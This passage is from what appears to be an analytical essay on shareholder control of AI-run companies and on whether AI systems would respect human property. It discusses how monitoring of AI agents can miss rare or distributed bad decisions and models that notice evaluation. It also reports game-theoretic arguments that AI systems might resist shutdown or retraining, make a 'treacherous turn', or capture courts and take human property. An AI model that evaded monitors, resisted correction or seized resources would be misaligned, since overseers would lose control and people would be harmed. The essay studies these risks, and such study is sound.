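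Monitoring an agent costs money as well. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, though this varies widely. If the example site's 10,000 chips had to do both, about 8,330 could do paid work and 1,670 would monitor it. The company would lose about $50 million a year in rent, a third of what its shareholders receive in a normal year. A competitor that skipped the monitoring would keep that money unless the law required both companies to monitor their agents.

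Most of the monitors are AI systems. At OpenAI, simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants shutdown in severe cases to eventually be fully automatic, and it expects AI models to do most security work soon. Automation could stop a rogue agent far sooner than people did in July, but owners would depend on one AI system to take compute back from another. They would need a way to overrule the monitoring system if it stopped the wrong thing or failed to act.

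## Where corporate ownership stops working at very large scale

Even owners who could replace an AI manager might find that their company had outgrown the conditions that make shares worth owning. A shareholder who takes no part in running a company relies on four things:

- somebody can monitor the managers for her
- she can sell her shares for close to their quoted price
- the company can pay for the damage it does
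- a state stronger than the company will enforce her title

The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* states some of these assumptions. People who save for old age by buying shares expect to know enough to choose them well, and expect the law to step in if somebody steals their shares or denies them a vote.

### Three million decisions a day

Suppose a company has 30,000 AI agents, as many as Anthropic's main internal platform, and each makes 100 decisions a day. The rate of 100 is an assumption. Ten directors do nothing for eight hours a day but read decisions, at one a minute:

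decisions made = 30,000 × 100 = 3,000,000

decisions read = 10 × 8 × 60 = 4,800

share read = 4,800 / 3,000,000 = 0.16%

Boards of human-run companies don't read every decision either, and directors who read a random sample of 4,800 a day would find any common problem. If one decision in 1,000 were improper, they would have a 99% chance each day of seeing at least one. But if bad decisions were as rare as the ones Anthropic's automated monitor blocks, about one in 47,000, the agents would make about 64 a day and the directors would have only a 10% chance of seeing any of them. Because they would spend only a minute on each decision, the directors would also miss a plan made up of many decisions that each look harmless.

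Owners can use AI to monitor AI, but the directors would then know only what the monitor passed on. If it read every decision and passed on the most suspicious one in every 1,000, the directors would have time to read the resulting 3,000 cases each day. This is far better than random sampling. But if the monitor missed 5% of bad decisions at random, about three a day would get through. If it ran on the same model as the agents, it might share their blind spots and miss every bad decision of a particular kind.

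Testing the monitor in advance has limits too. Anthropic told investors that its models may detect when it is evaluating them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). It also warned that AI-assisted research could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of before selling shares, so neither statement measures how bad the problem is. Shareholders could reduce the problem by hiring monitors from a rival developer, much as companies hire outside auditors.

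### Selling shares in a very large company

A shareholder who doesn't trust the monitoring can sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first offering (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The company sold about 980 million shares, roughly 7% of those outstanding, at $83 each. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that this price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion.

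Someone with $10,000 of these shares can sell them in seconds, but Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion worth at the offer price. To sell its whole stake at once, either company would need more buyers than the largest initial public offering in history attracted. It would probably have to sell over several years or accept a lower price.

Even small shareholders would struggle to sell if many of them wanted to for the same reason, such as news that nobody could control the company's agents. The price would fall before most of them had sold. A company's market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, but its owners could never all sell at that price. If one company made up 60% of the world's wealth, everything else combined would be worth only two-thirds as much as its shares, which is too little to buy them all at that price.

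Being able to sell their shares matters more to owners who cannot outvote the people in charge. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Amazon and Google receive non-voting shares, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### Damage that exceeds the company's value

Because of limited liability, people harmed by a company depend on its assets and insurance for compensation. Section 162 of the Delaware General Corporation Law limits what shareholders must pay creditors to any amount they still owe for their shares.

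At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The company has told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that its insurance might be inadequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Size by itself helps victims, because a rich company can pay for a larger accident than a poor one. The difficulty arises when the possible damage grows faster than the company. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion could spend $20 billion to reduce the risk of a $10 trillion accident by one percentage point:

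benefit to everyone = 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

benefit to shareholders = 1% × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion

The precaution is worth five times what it costs, but shareholders who thought only of their own money would reject it, because they would lose no more in a $10 trillion accident than in a $1.5 trillion one. A regulator could require the precaution if it understood the risk and could enforce the order.

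### Companies that own each other

Companies can also weaken their shareholders' control through a cross-holding, an arrangement in which companies own shares in one another. Two companies each earn e a year from their own customers, and each owns a fraction c of the other. Both pay out everything they receive. Let V be what each is worth, measured as the income it can pay out in a year. This consists of its own earnings plus its share of the other company's payout:

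V = e + c × V

V = e / (1 − c)

Outside shareholders own the remaining 1 − c of each company, so they receive:

(1 − c) × V = e

They still receive all the earnings, however large the cross-holding is. Their share of the votes shrinks, though, if the companies can vote the shares they hold in each other. With e at $100 billion:

| Fraction of each company owned by the other | Annual payout of each company | Amount outsiders receive from each | Outsiders' share of votes |
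|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | $100 billion | 100% |
| 20% | $125 billion | $100 billion | 80% |
| 50% | $200 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| 60% | $250 billion | $100 billion | 40% |
| 90% | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

Once c is above one half, each board can elect the other, so the two boards could keep each other in office even if every outside shareholder voted against them. An AI agent that managed both companies could arrange this without negotiating with anyone.

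Outsiders receive all the earnings only if the companies pay everything out. Delaware law says that directors "may" pay dividends and lets them set money aside for any proper purpose. If each company pays out a fraction d of what it receives, outsiders get:

(1 − c) × d × e / (1 − c × d)

When both companies pay out half and have no cross-holding, outsiders receive $50 billion from each. With a 60% cross-holding, they receive only about $29 billion from each, because each company also keeps half of the dividend it gets from the other. If payouts stop, outsiders receive nothing unless they sell their shares. The retained money can compound, which is how AI-directed capital overtook the rest in the earlier growth calculation.

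### The ban on voting cross-held shares

Section 160(c) of the Delaware Code prevents the two boards from keeping themselves in office this way. A company's shares carry no vote if they belong to the company itself or to another company in which it holds a majority of the votes. If each company owned 60% of the other, neither could vote those shares, so the outside shareholders who own the remaining 40% of each company would have all the votes.

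Outsiders may be weaker when the cross-holding is slightly too small for the voting ban to apply. At 45%, the cross-held shares could normally vote, and outsiders would hold the other 55%. To defeat the existing board, challengers would need more than 50 of those 55 percentage points, or about 91% of the outsiders' votes.

American judges have opposed such arrangements since at least 1826, and Delaware has had a rule against them since 1883. A 2021 amendment extended the rule to shares held through partnerships and other noncorporate entities, according to RASi's *Corporations' Shares* (2021). New York has a similar majority test (New York Business Corporation Law's *Qualification of voters*). The District of Columbia also has one, with an exception for "special circumstances" (D.C. Code's *Voting entitlement of shares*).

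*Speiser v. Baker* (Allen, 1987), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how people can structure companies to avoid the rule. Marvin Speiser and Leon Baker controlled a listed company, Health-Chem, while owning less than 35% of its equity. A second company, Health Med, held 42% of Health-Chem's shares. Health-Chem owned 95% of Health Med's equity, but through a special class of stock that carried only about 9% of the votes, so it did not hold the majority of votes needed for the rule to apply.

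Chancellor William Allen refused to dismiss Baker's claim that Health Med could not vote its shares. He accepted that the arrangement passed the majority test, but reasoned that the shares could still "belong to" Health-Chem because the structure's only purpose was to silence Health-Chem's public shareholders. Excluding those votes would have raised the public's voting power from 40% to 65.6%.

A larger ring of companies would be a harder case. If five companies each owned 15% of each of the other four, together they would hold 60% of every company in the ring, but none would have a majority in any other. A court would have to find that they were acting as one, or extend Allen's reasoning well beyond two companies. Somebody would also have to sue. Health-Chem's structure worked for years without a complaint from public shareholders, and the dispute reached court only because Speiser and Baker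 fell out, which two copies of the same AI agent might never do.

Delaware's draft bill would forbid one AIC from owning another, but ordinary companies could still hold shares in one another. Because these companies are banned from voting those shares, boards are also free to stop paying dividends.

Chip and cloud companies are already buying shares in their customers. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its public offering. The ownership runs one way, from supplier to customer, so these are not cross-holdings. Several of the companies that sell Anthropic compute now also profit as shareholders when it grows, so they may be less willing to stop supplying it.

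### Companies that governed

Rules about votes and dividends work only while a state can make companies obey them. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, became what the historian Philip Stern calls a company-state. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It also ran courts, minted coins and fought wars, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men.

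The East India Company's shareholders in London elected directors who governed millions of people in India. The directors had trouble monitoring their staff there because a letter took about six months to arrive. Officials in India made most decisions themselves and often used them to get rich. The people they governed had no shares and no effective way to remove them.

Britain took control of the East India Company gradually. Parliament lent it money when it nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and imposed new rules on it the following year. In 1784 ministers gained the power to supervise its government of India. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army.

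The East India Company's shareholders kept their income much longer than their control. An act of 1833 guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year, paid out of Indian taxes. The British government bought them out in 1874 at twice the face value of their stock. A state that wanted to take over a vast AI company without a fight could offer its shareholders a similar deal.

The Dutch East India Company's charter promised investors that they could withdraw their money after ten years. In 1612 the Dutch government released the company from this promise, so investors who wanted to leave had to sell their shares to someone else. The company became insolvent in the 1790s, and the state took over its possessions and debts.

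Both East India companies had their headquarters, directors and most of their shareholders in Europe, where the state was much stronger than they were. Today's AI companies are in a similar position, since police can reach their data centres and executives. The comparison would be less reassuring if the police, the tax office and the army all came to run on one company's AI systems, because the East India companies supplied their home governments with money but never operated them.

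### OpenAI's warning and its profit cap

OpenAI warned buyers of stakes in OpenAI Global, LLC, its former for-profit arm, that they could lose everything and should think of their investment as a kind of donation. It also said it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The company put its mission ahead of profit and reserved the right to reinvest all its cash. According to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*, the warning was still in place when a funding round led by SoftBank valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

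Investors could rationally accept this warning. If money lost its role, their other savings would lose their value too, so avoiding OpenAI would not have protected them.

OpenAI used to cap what investors could earn. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap was to go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

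OpenAI later gave up its cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 its board wrote that investors, "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity" (quoted in Daring Fireball, *OpenAI's Board, Paraphrased*, 2024). In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced a normal structure in which everyone has stock. He argued that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* gives another possible reason. Investors in two recent funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain dates. But the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the company in March 2026 (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026).

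The change matters most if AI becomes enormously profitable. This comparison assumes that investors put in $10 billion in total, and that under the new structure the nonprofit owns a quarter of the shares:

| Total paid out over time | Nonprofit's amount with a 100-times cap | Nonprofit's amount with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $125 billion |
| $1.33 trillion | $0.33 trillion | $0.33 trillion |
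| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5 trillion |

OpenAI's nonprofit does better with shares than with the profit cap in every outcome below $1.33 trillion. But the cap would have given it nearly everything in the outcomes OpenAI's founders worried about most.

### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise to share very large profits without changing who owns it. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any profit that is large compared with the whole world's output. They offered these rates as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume world output of about $110 trillion, the figure implied by *The Intelligence Dividend*, a later variant of the idea:

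| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Donation from profit in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

A company that earned 2% of world output, or $2.2 trillion, would donate about $230 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit. The bands depend on world output, so they would rise with the economy. The lower band would also give companies practice paying before the sums became large.

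O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors could lawfully sign such a contract because it would probably never cost the company anything and might improve its reputation. They knew of no company that had ever reached the 1% threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, the world's most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of it.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause does nothing until wealth is already extremely concentrated. By then it would also be harder to enforce, because courts would face a company whose profits equal perhaps a tenth of the world's output. The company could also reduce what it owes by keeping profits artificially low through unnecessary capital spending, as O'Keefe and colleagues themselves mention. An AI manager that preferred to reinvest might do this without meaning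 to evade anything.

One variant would require the company to issue shares to a nonprofit once its profits crossed a threshold. If those shares carried votes, the nonprofit would gain some control as well as money.

*The Intelligence Dividend* sets the threshold for donations at 0.25% of world output and raises the rate to 25% above 1%. It would also charge AI data centres with more than 25 megawatts of chips a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity. At $5, a site running around the clock at 1,246 megawatts, the capacity of Colossus 2, would pay about $55 million a year. That is very little for such a site, but cross-holdings or new subsidiaries would do little to avoid the fee, because it depends on metered electricity use regardless of who owns the company.

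### Whether today's shares would carry over

If AI makes the economy thousands of times larger, today's shareholders might own the same share of it as they do now, or almost nothing. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* started much of the recent dispute by arguing that existing wealth would become more important once money could buy the work that talented people do now. The concern it raises is not poverty, since if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

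What a shareholding would be worth depends on three quantities:

future value = value today × growth of the economy × fraction of its original share that it keeps

If the economy grows 10,000-fold, a $10,000 stock holding becomes $100 million if it grows as fast as the economy, but only $1 million if its share of the economy falls to a hundredth of what it was. In the second case, the owner would still be a hundred times richer, but she would have lost 99% of her relative economic power.

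Shareholdings can shrink in this relative sense without anyone breaking the law. If a company issued 20% more shares every year for 20 years, an investor who bought none of them would see her fraction of the company fall to 2.6% of what it was. She might not lose money, since the new shareholders would have paid for their shares, but she would have much less influence.

AI systems and compute could also outgrow today's assets as a form of capital, as factories outgrew land in Millidge's example of the English aristocracy. But investors who already own shares in the companies that build AI systems and compute have a claim on this new capital, while most English landowners had no claim on the first factories.

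*On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. It argues that an AI system hostile to people would keep everything for itself, while one that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built. A chief executive whose AI system obeyed only him would not resign just because the board had a legal right to remove him. A far more intelligent system could also persuade people to sign away their property in legally valid transfers.

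A reply below the essay, evidently by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that property could survive, as one possibility among many. He suggests that successful AI systems may follow a written specification, as companies now intend, that tells them to serve users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. Companies and governments could then get through the transition with their institutions largely intact, partly because rich people would want to keep them and partly because nobody would have time to design others. He thinks a chief executive would find it hard to redirect the AI secretly, because the executive would have to replace the safety researchers with loyal but very capable people, then alter every important model over several months without anyone reporting it.

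Other commenters doubt that current models follow their specifications reliably enough for this, since the models sometimes cheat on programming tasks. One of these commenters also argues that a small committee overseeing obedient AI systems could displace shareholders, as new elites have used earlier technologies to displace old ones. Alexander answers that such a committee would need the cooperation of people who are already powerful, and that these people, some of them probably large shareholders, would want money to keep its value.

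His reply is a stronger argument that money would survive than that everyone would keep their present share of it. Powerful shareholders could bargain to keep their own holdings because the committee needed their cooperation, but a retired teacher with an index fund could not. A board with authority over the AI systems could protect large holders while issuing new shares or stopping dividends.

Many nobles kept much of their land through the French Revolution, and in 1825 the restored monarchy compensated those whose estates the revolutionaries had sold. But in 1793 the revolutionary government abolished feudal dues, the payments that peasants owed nobles by law, without compensation. A share is more like a feudal due than like land, because it consists entirely of rights that other people have to honour. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that even shares in a stock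 market a thousand times larger would mean something only if AI systems had their own reasons to uphold the law behind them.

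## Whether AI systems and humans would respect each other's property

AI systems would have a reason to respect human property if they could get more by trading with people than by taking what people own. Salib and Goldstein use game theory to work out when this would be true. Their game treats humans and AI systems as two players, although each side would really contain many decision-makers. In the game, the AI systems might win a war against humanity, but would not be certain to.

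### Why each side attacks under present law

Each player can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking means shutting an AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For AI systems, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The numbers show how much each side gets of what it wants, with the AI systems' payoff first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
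|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave them alone, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

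In setting the payoffs, Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the resources the loser would have used, but that fighting destroys some of those resources, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. They also assume that attacking is better than waiting and having to defend. They accept that the real situation could be a milder game, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

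Present law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI system as its developer's property. A system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth much less to the developer than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the developer has good reason to retire it. If the system resists, courts and police will take the developer's side. The system would then face the government as well as the company, and a limited attack would only provoke a stronger response. Humans face the same problem if they disable a dangerous system only temporarily.

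### Why a promise of peace is fragile

Humans and AI systems could sign a contract not to attack each other, but no court could enforce it. If one side broke the contract and won, no independent court would be left to hear the case, and the losing side might not survive to bring it.

A law against deleting AI systems would do somewhat better. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans may no longer destroy an AI system but can still make it work for them. If it obeys, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI system would get only 1,000 by fighting back, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to act differently.

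This peace depends on the exact numbers. The AI system needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000, so the two sides must have more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both, and they would return to the prisoner's dilemma. People would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, and an AI system that expected this would attack first.

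Under this law, people would be less safe if they stopped exploiting the AI system and ignored it instead, because it could then get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by keeping the peace.

### How repeated trade changes the game

Ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce. Suppose people sell an AI system some computing time in return for a vaccine. Without a court, this is a prisoner's dilemma too. Each side gets 3 if both deliver and 1 if neither does. If only one delivers, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A court can make the side that cheated pay compensation, which leaves each side with 2 after legal costs, so both do better by delivering. For this to work in both directions, AI systems need the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue.

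A deal worth 3 is no match for an attack worth 5,000, but the two sides can fight an all-out war only once and can trade every day. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001. The original game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best response to a side that trades, but attacking is still the best response to a side that attacks. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all trust one another to stay at their posts. The amount of trust it takes depends on what the trade is worth. Let V be the total value of trade to each side and p the probability that the other side will trade and not attack at the start:

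value of trading = p × V

value of attacking = p × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

Trading is better for each side when p, the probability that the other side will trade, is greater than 1,000 / (V − 4,000), where V is each side's payoff if both trade. If V is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. If V is 10,000, a probability of 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore value AI rights partly as a signal. If people granted the rights while AI systems were still too weak to demand them, they would give up profits they could have kept. That would be good evidence that they meant to go on trading.

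The model's treatment of time favors trade. It sets an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when the attack comes, as if war wiped out everything the attacker had already earned. A real attacker might keep those earnings, and would then compare 5,000 with the value of the trade still to come. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would plan to attack then, and so would have a reason to attack before the other did. Salib and Goldstein accept that the game must have no known end.

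They also leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and say it would only raise the number of deals required. That is too optimistic. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, endless trade is worth:

3 + 3 × (1 − d) + 3 × (1 − d)² + ... = 3 / d

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, both sides could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace. With one deal a month, they could discount it by only 0.7% a year. These limits depend on invented payoffs, but trade keeps the peace best between parties that deal with each other often and expect to be around for a long time. Trade would therefore do less to keep the peace with an AI system that expects its developer to replace it next year.

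Among people, trade and peace tend to go together. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But both sides in all these cases were humans, who need much the same things to live and cannot copy themselves.

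### What people could still sell

Trade can keep the peace only if people have something to offer. They might, even if AI systems become better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose AI systems want research done and also need someone to take care of their machines:

| | Research it could produce | Care it could produce instead | Research given up per unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
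| One chip-hour | 100 units | 50 units | 2 units |
| One human hour | 1 unit | 2 units | 0.5 units |

In an hour, the AI system can produce 100 times as much research as the person, or 25 times as much care. But to produce a unit of care, the AI system gives up two units of research, while the person gives up only half a unit, so both can gain by trading one unit of care for one of research. In an hour, the person can produce two units of care and trade them for two units of research, twice what she could have produced herself. The AI system gives up two units of research instead of the four it would have lost by providing that care itself.

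AI systems would still have reason to trade with humans if they became smarter. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers. Any computing time it spent steering a repair robot would be time not spent finding primes, so it might hire people to look after its servers and give them vaccine formulas in return. The more it could do with an hour of computing, the more it would gain by leaving such work to people.

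However, the person also has to eat and keep warm. Suppose the energy and land she needs for each hour of work could run a chip for 0.1 hours. The AI system could use them to produce 5 units of care, while she provides only 2. Measured in research, her upkeep is worth 10 units to the AI system, which would pay at most 4 for her work. Her wage could cover her upkeep only if it took less than 0.04 chip-hours to support her for each hour of work. If chips became ten times as productive, that limit would fall to 0.004. She would have to live on what she owned, such as shares, land or part of a power station.

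An AI system could then gain more by taking her property than by trading for her labour. If they trade one for one, it gains 2 units of research from each hour of trade with her. It would gain 10 by taking the resources that support her, minus whatever it lost in any fight. Comparative advantage explains why an AI system might trade with people instead of ignoring them, but not why it would trade instead of stealing from them.

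Salib and Goldstein accept much of this, writing that an AI system short of energy might "let humans starve in the dark". But they reply that chips may be scarcer than energy, and people don't need AI chips to survive. A capable system might also end an energy shortage, for example by developing fusion power. Some human skills, especially in delicate physical work, could stay useful longer than expected.

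The reply about chips works only while chips remain the bottleneck. Every new chip needs electricity and space in a building, so AI systems that could make chips as easily as they build power stations would eventually compete with people for land and energy again. How soon that would happen depends on engineering that nobody can yet predict.

People could also sell the resources they own, but only until they run out. When a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein pointed to what economists call cost disease. As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufacturing's share of the economy shrank, and sectors that still relied on slow human work took a larger share. Human services could grow as a share of the economy in the same way, as in Trammell's model, but only if buyers still wanted them and had their own money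 to pay for them.

### When one side expects to become much stronger

The bargain can survive an unequal balance of power, though on worse terms for the weaker side. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI systems' chance of winning rises to 90%, they can expect 72% from war and humans 8%. Peace is still possible, but the AI systems would reject any division that leaves humans more than 28%.

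The change from one balance to the other is more dangerous than either balance. Suppose humans would win a war today with a probability of 90% but expect this to fall to 10%. Fighting now is worth 72% of today's resources to them. If they wait, they can hope to keep at most 28% of whatever exists later:

growth needed to make waiting worthwhile = 72 / 28 ≈ 2.6

Humans do better by attacking now unless the economy grows to at least 2.6 times its present size before the balance of power shifts toward AI systems. Political scientists call this incentive to attack a rising rival the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer, but this works only if they get richer fast enough. Some historians see the First World War as a preventive war of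 this kind, even though the countries that fought it had traded heavily with one another.

An AI system that expects to become stronger has the opposite incentive, which is to cooperate for now and attack later, in a "treacherous turn". Salib and Goldstein concede that property rights could make the eventual war worse if they helped a moderately powerful system become an overwhelming one. They answer that without those rights the war would probably have come sooner. This is true in their model, where both sides always attack under present law, but it is less certain in practice, where the incentives to attack may be weaker.

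Under the proposal, AI systems could not buy weapons or redesign their own minds, and they would have no right to copy themselves without oversight. They would also have no general right to privacy, because humans and AI systems find it harder to compromise when they cannot judge each other's strength. Fines would depend on how much an offence helped the system gain power, since some offences, such as secretly stockpiling weapons, may harm nobody at first.

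People could also make war less worthwhile for AI systems, for example with an off switch that sometimes worked. Suppose an AI system whose attack failed would get nothing. In the first table, if the switch worked more than 40% of the time, attacking peaceful humans would be worth less than 0.6 × 5,000 = 3,000 on average, so the system would do better to leave them alone. Salib and Goldstein also suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips. This would hurt AI systems much more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on simpler hardware.

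These measures work only on an AI system that people can still hurt. A system that could defeat people with almost no losses, and had no use for human work, would have no reason to trade with them, and Salib and Goldstein do not claim otherwise. They think a system would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point.

### Courts and banks run by AI systems

The gains from trade also depend on somebody enforcing the contracts. Suppose a court corrects a breach with probability q. A side that breaks a contract while the other performs gets 2 if the court acts and 5 if it does not:

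value of cheating = 2 × q + 5 × (1 − q)

Let q be the chance that a court enforces a contract. A party that keeps the contract gets 3, and cheating gets it less than that on average only if q is above two-thirds. If courts enforced every contract against people but only half of those against AI systems, an AI system that cheated a person would get 3.5 on average instead of 3. People would notice and stop trading with AI systems, which would end the trade that was supposed to prevent a war.

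The podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggested that reputation might protect property without courts. His phone had recently been stolen in Britain, and pursuing the matter there would have cost more than the phone. He added that most companies treat customers well because they fear bad publicity, not lawsuits. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. A company like Apple could hardly make large deals with strangers if anyone who knew its passwords could lawfully empty its accounts. AI agents are in roughly that position today because they legally own nothing.

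If AI systems came to run the courts, the banks and the police, people could end up in the same position. A bank balance is an entry in a database, and a land title is useless if nobody will remove an intruder. Salib and Goldstein argue that a peace treaty between humans and AI systems would fail because neither side can credibly promise not to capture the institutions that enforce contracts. The same problem applies to a contract over a single vaccine if one side has already captured the court.

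Foreign companies and immigrants usually cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because doing so would lose the government their trade. People might have similar protection in an economy that AI systems governed, but it would weaken as their work lost value, just when they most needed to live off what they owned.

People could lose their property without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a woman lives on $40,000 a year from shares and owns a house on land that a data centre would rent for $500,000 a year. An annual tax of 10% of the land's rental value would cost her $50,000, more than her entire income. An AI judge that enforced the tax would be applying the same law to every landowner, but only those who could not put their land to its most profitable use would have to sell.

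### Whether human and AI titles depend on the same law

People with little to sell and no power to fight back might still keep their property if AI systems needed the same property law themselves. The economist Robin Hanson has long made a similar argument. In a 2009 essay, "Prefer Law to Values", he wrote that people should care more about sharing a good legal system with robots than about giving them the right values. If AI systems rely on shared laws to keep the peace among themselves, voiding humans' property rights would cast doubt on their own.

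Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that once expropriation becomes normal, every owner has to fear being next. He adds that even owners who keep everything find less to buy, because other people stop working and investing. His example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, gaining about $3,000 per resident, but they don't.

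AI systems can have a motive to keep property secure only if they own some. Assadi therefore wants to give them property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi says that AI systems that owned property would be more reluctant to do anything that made property in general less secure, including stealing everything people have.

A simple calculation shows when the fear of being next would be enough. Suppose humans own a fraction h of everything, and AI systems could seize it and share it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI system's wealth would be multiplied by 1 / (1 − h). But the seizure would also set a precedent, which adds a probability x that the system later loses everything itself. On average, seizing human property pays only if:

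(1 − x) / (1 − h) > 1, which means x < h

If humans own 10% of all wealth, AI systems that care about their expected wealth would be deterred from seizing it if trying added more than a 10% risk of losing everything they own. If humans own 1%, a risk of just over 1% is enough. Human property could therefore become safer as it became a smaller part of the economy. Similarly, the Amish keep their farms in the United States partly because nobody would gain much by taking them.

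Critics of Hanson's argument think x could be close to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, explained why in "AGI Ruin" (2022). He expects that if twenty superintelligent systems with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They might be able to verify each other's promises by examining each other's code, which people could not do reliably. AI systems are also easy to distinguish from humans, so they could agree to take property only from humans without leading one another to expect the same treatment.

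This reply has some historical support. European settlers in North America took land from indigenous peoples while enforcing strict property law among themselves. This did not make the settlers' own titles less secure, since everyone could tell whose land would be taken.

Salib and Goldstein cite a less clear-cut case from Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Other merchants could not recover their loans once a debtor was in prison, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. The damage spread well beyond the intended victims, as Hanson and Assadi would expect. But a shared interest in secure property did not stop the seizures, because the Inquisition kept the money while others bore the losses, and it was independent enough that the king and the nobility could do little about it.

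AI systems might find it harder than the settlers did to take others' property without endangering their own, because each system has to expect newer models to overtake it. A system that helps establish that the strong may take from the obsolete could soon be obsolete itself, and it cannot be sure that its successors will take only from humans. It would have much less reason to worry if its successors shared its goals, and identical copies might not need separate property at all.

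The disagreement is partly about how well AI systems with different goals could coordinate. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July showed that AI agents can organise themselves without permission. But they were all working on the same test, so they had no property to divide and little reason to distrust one another. Alaska is also a weak example, because its residents are fellow citizens, friends and relatives of the people who might rob them.

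### Experiments on trade among AI agents

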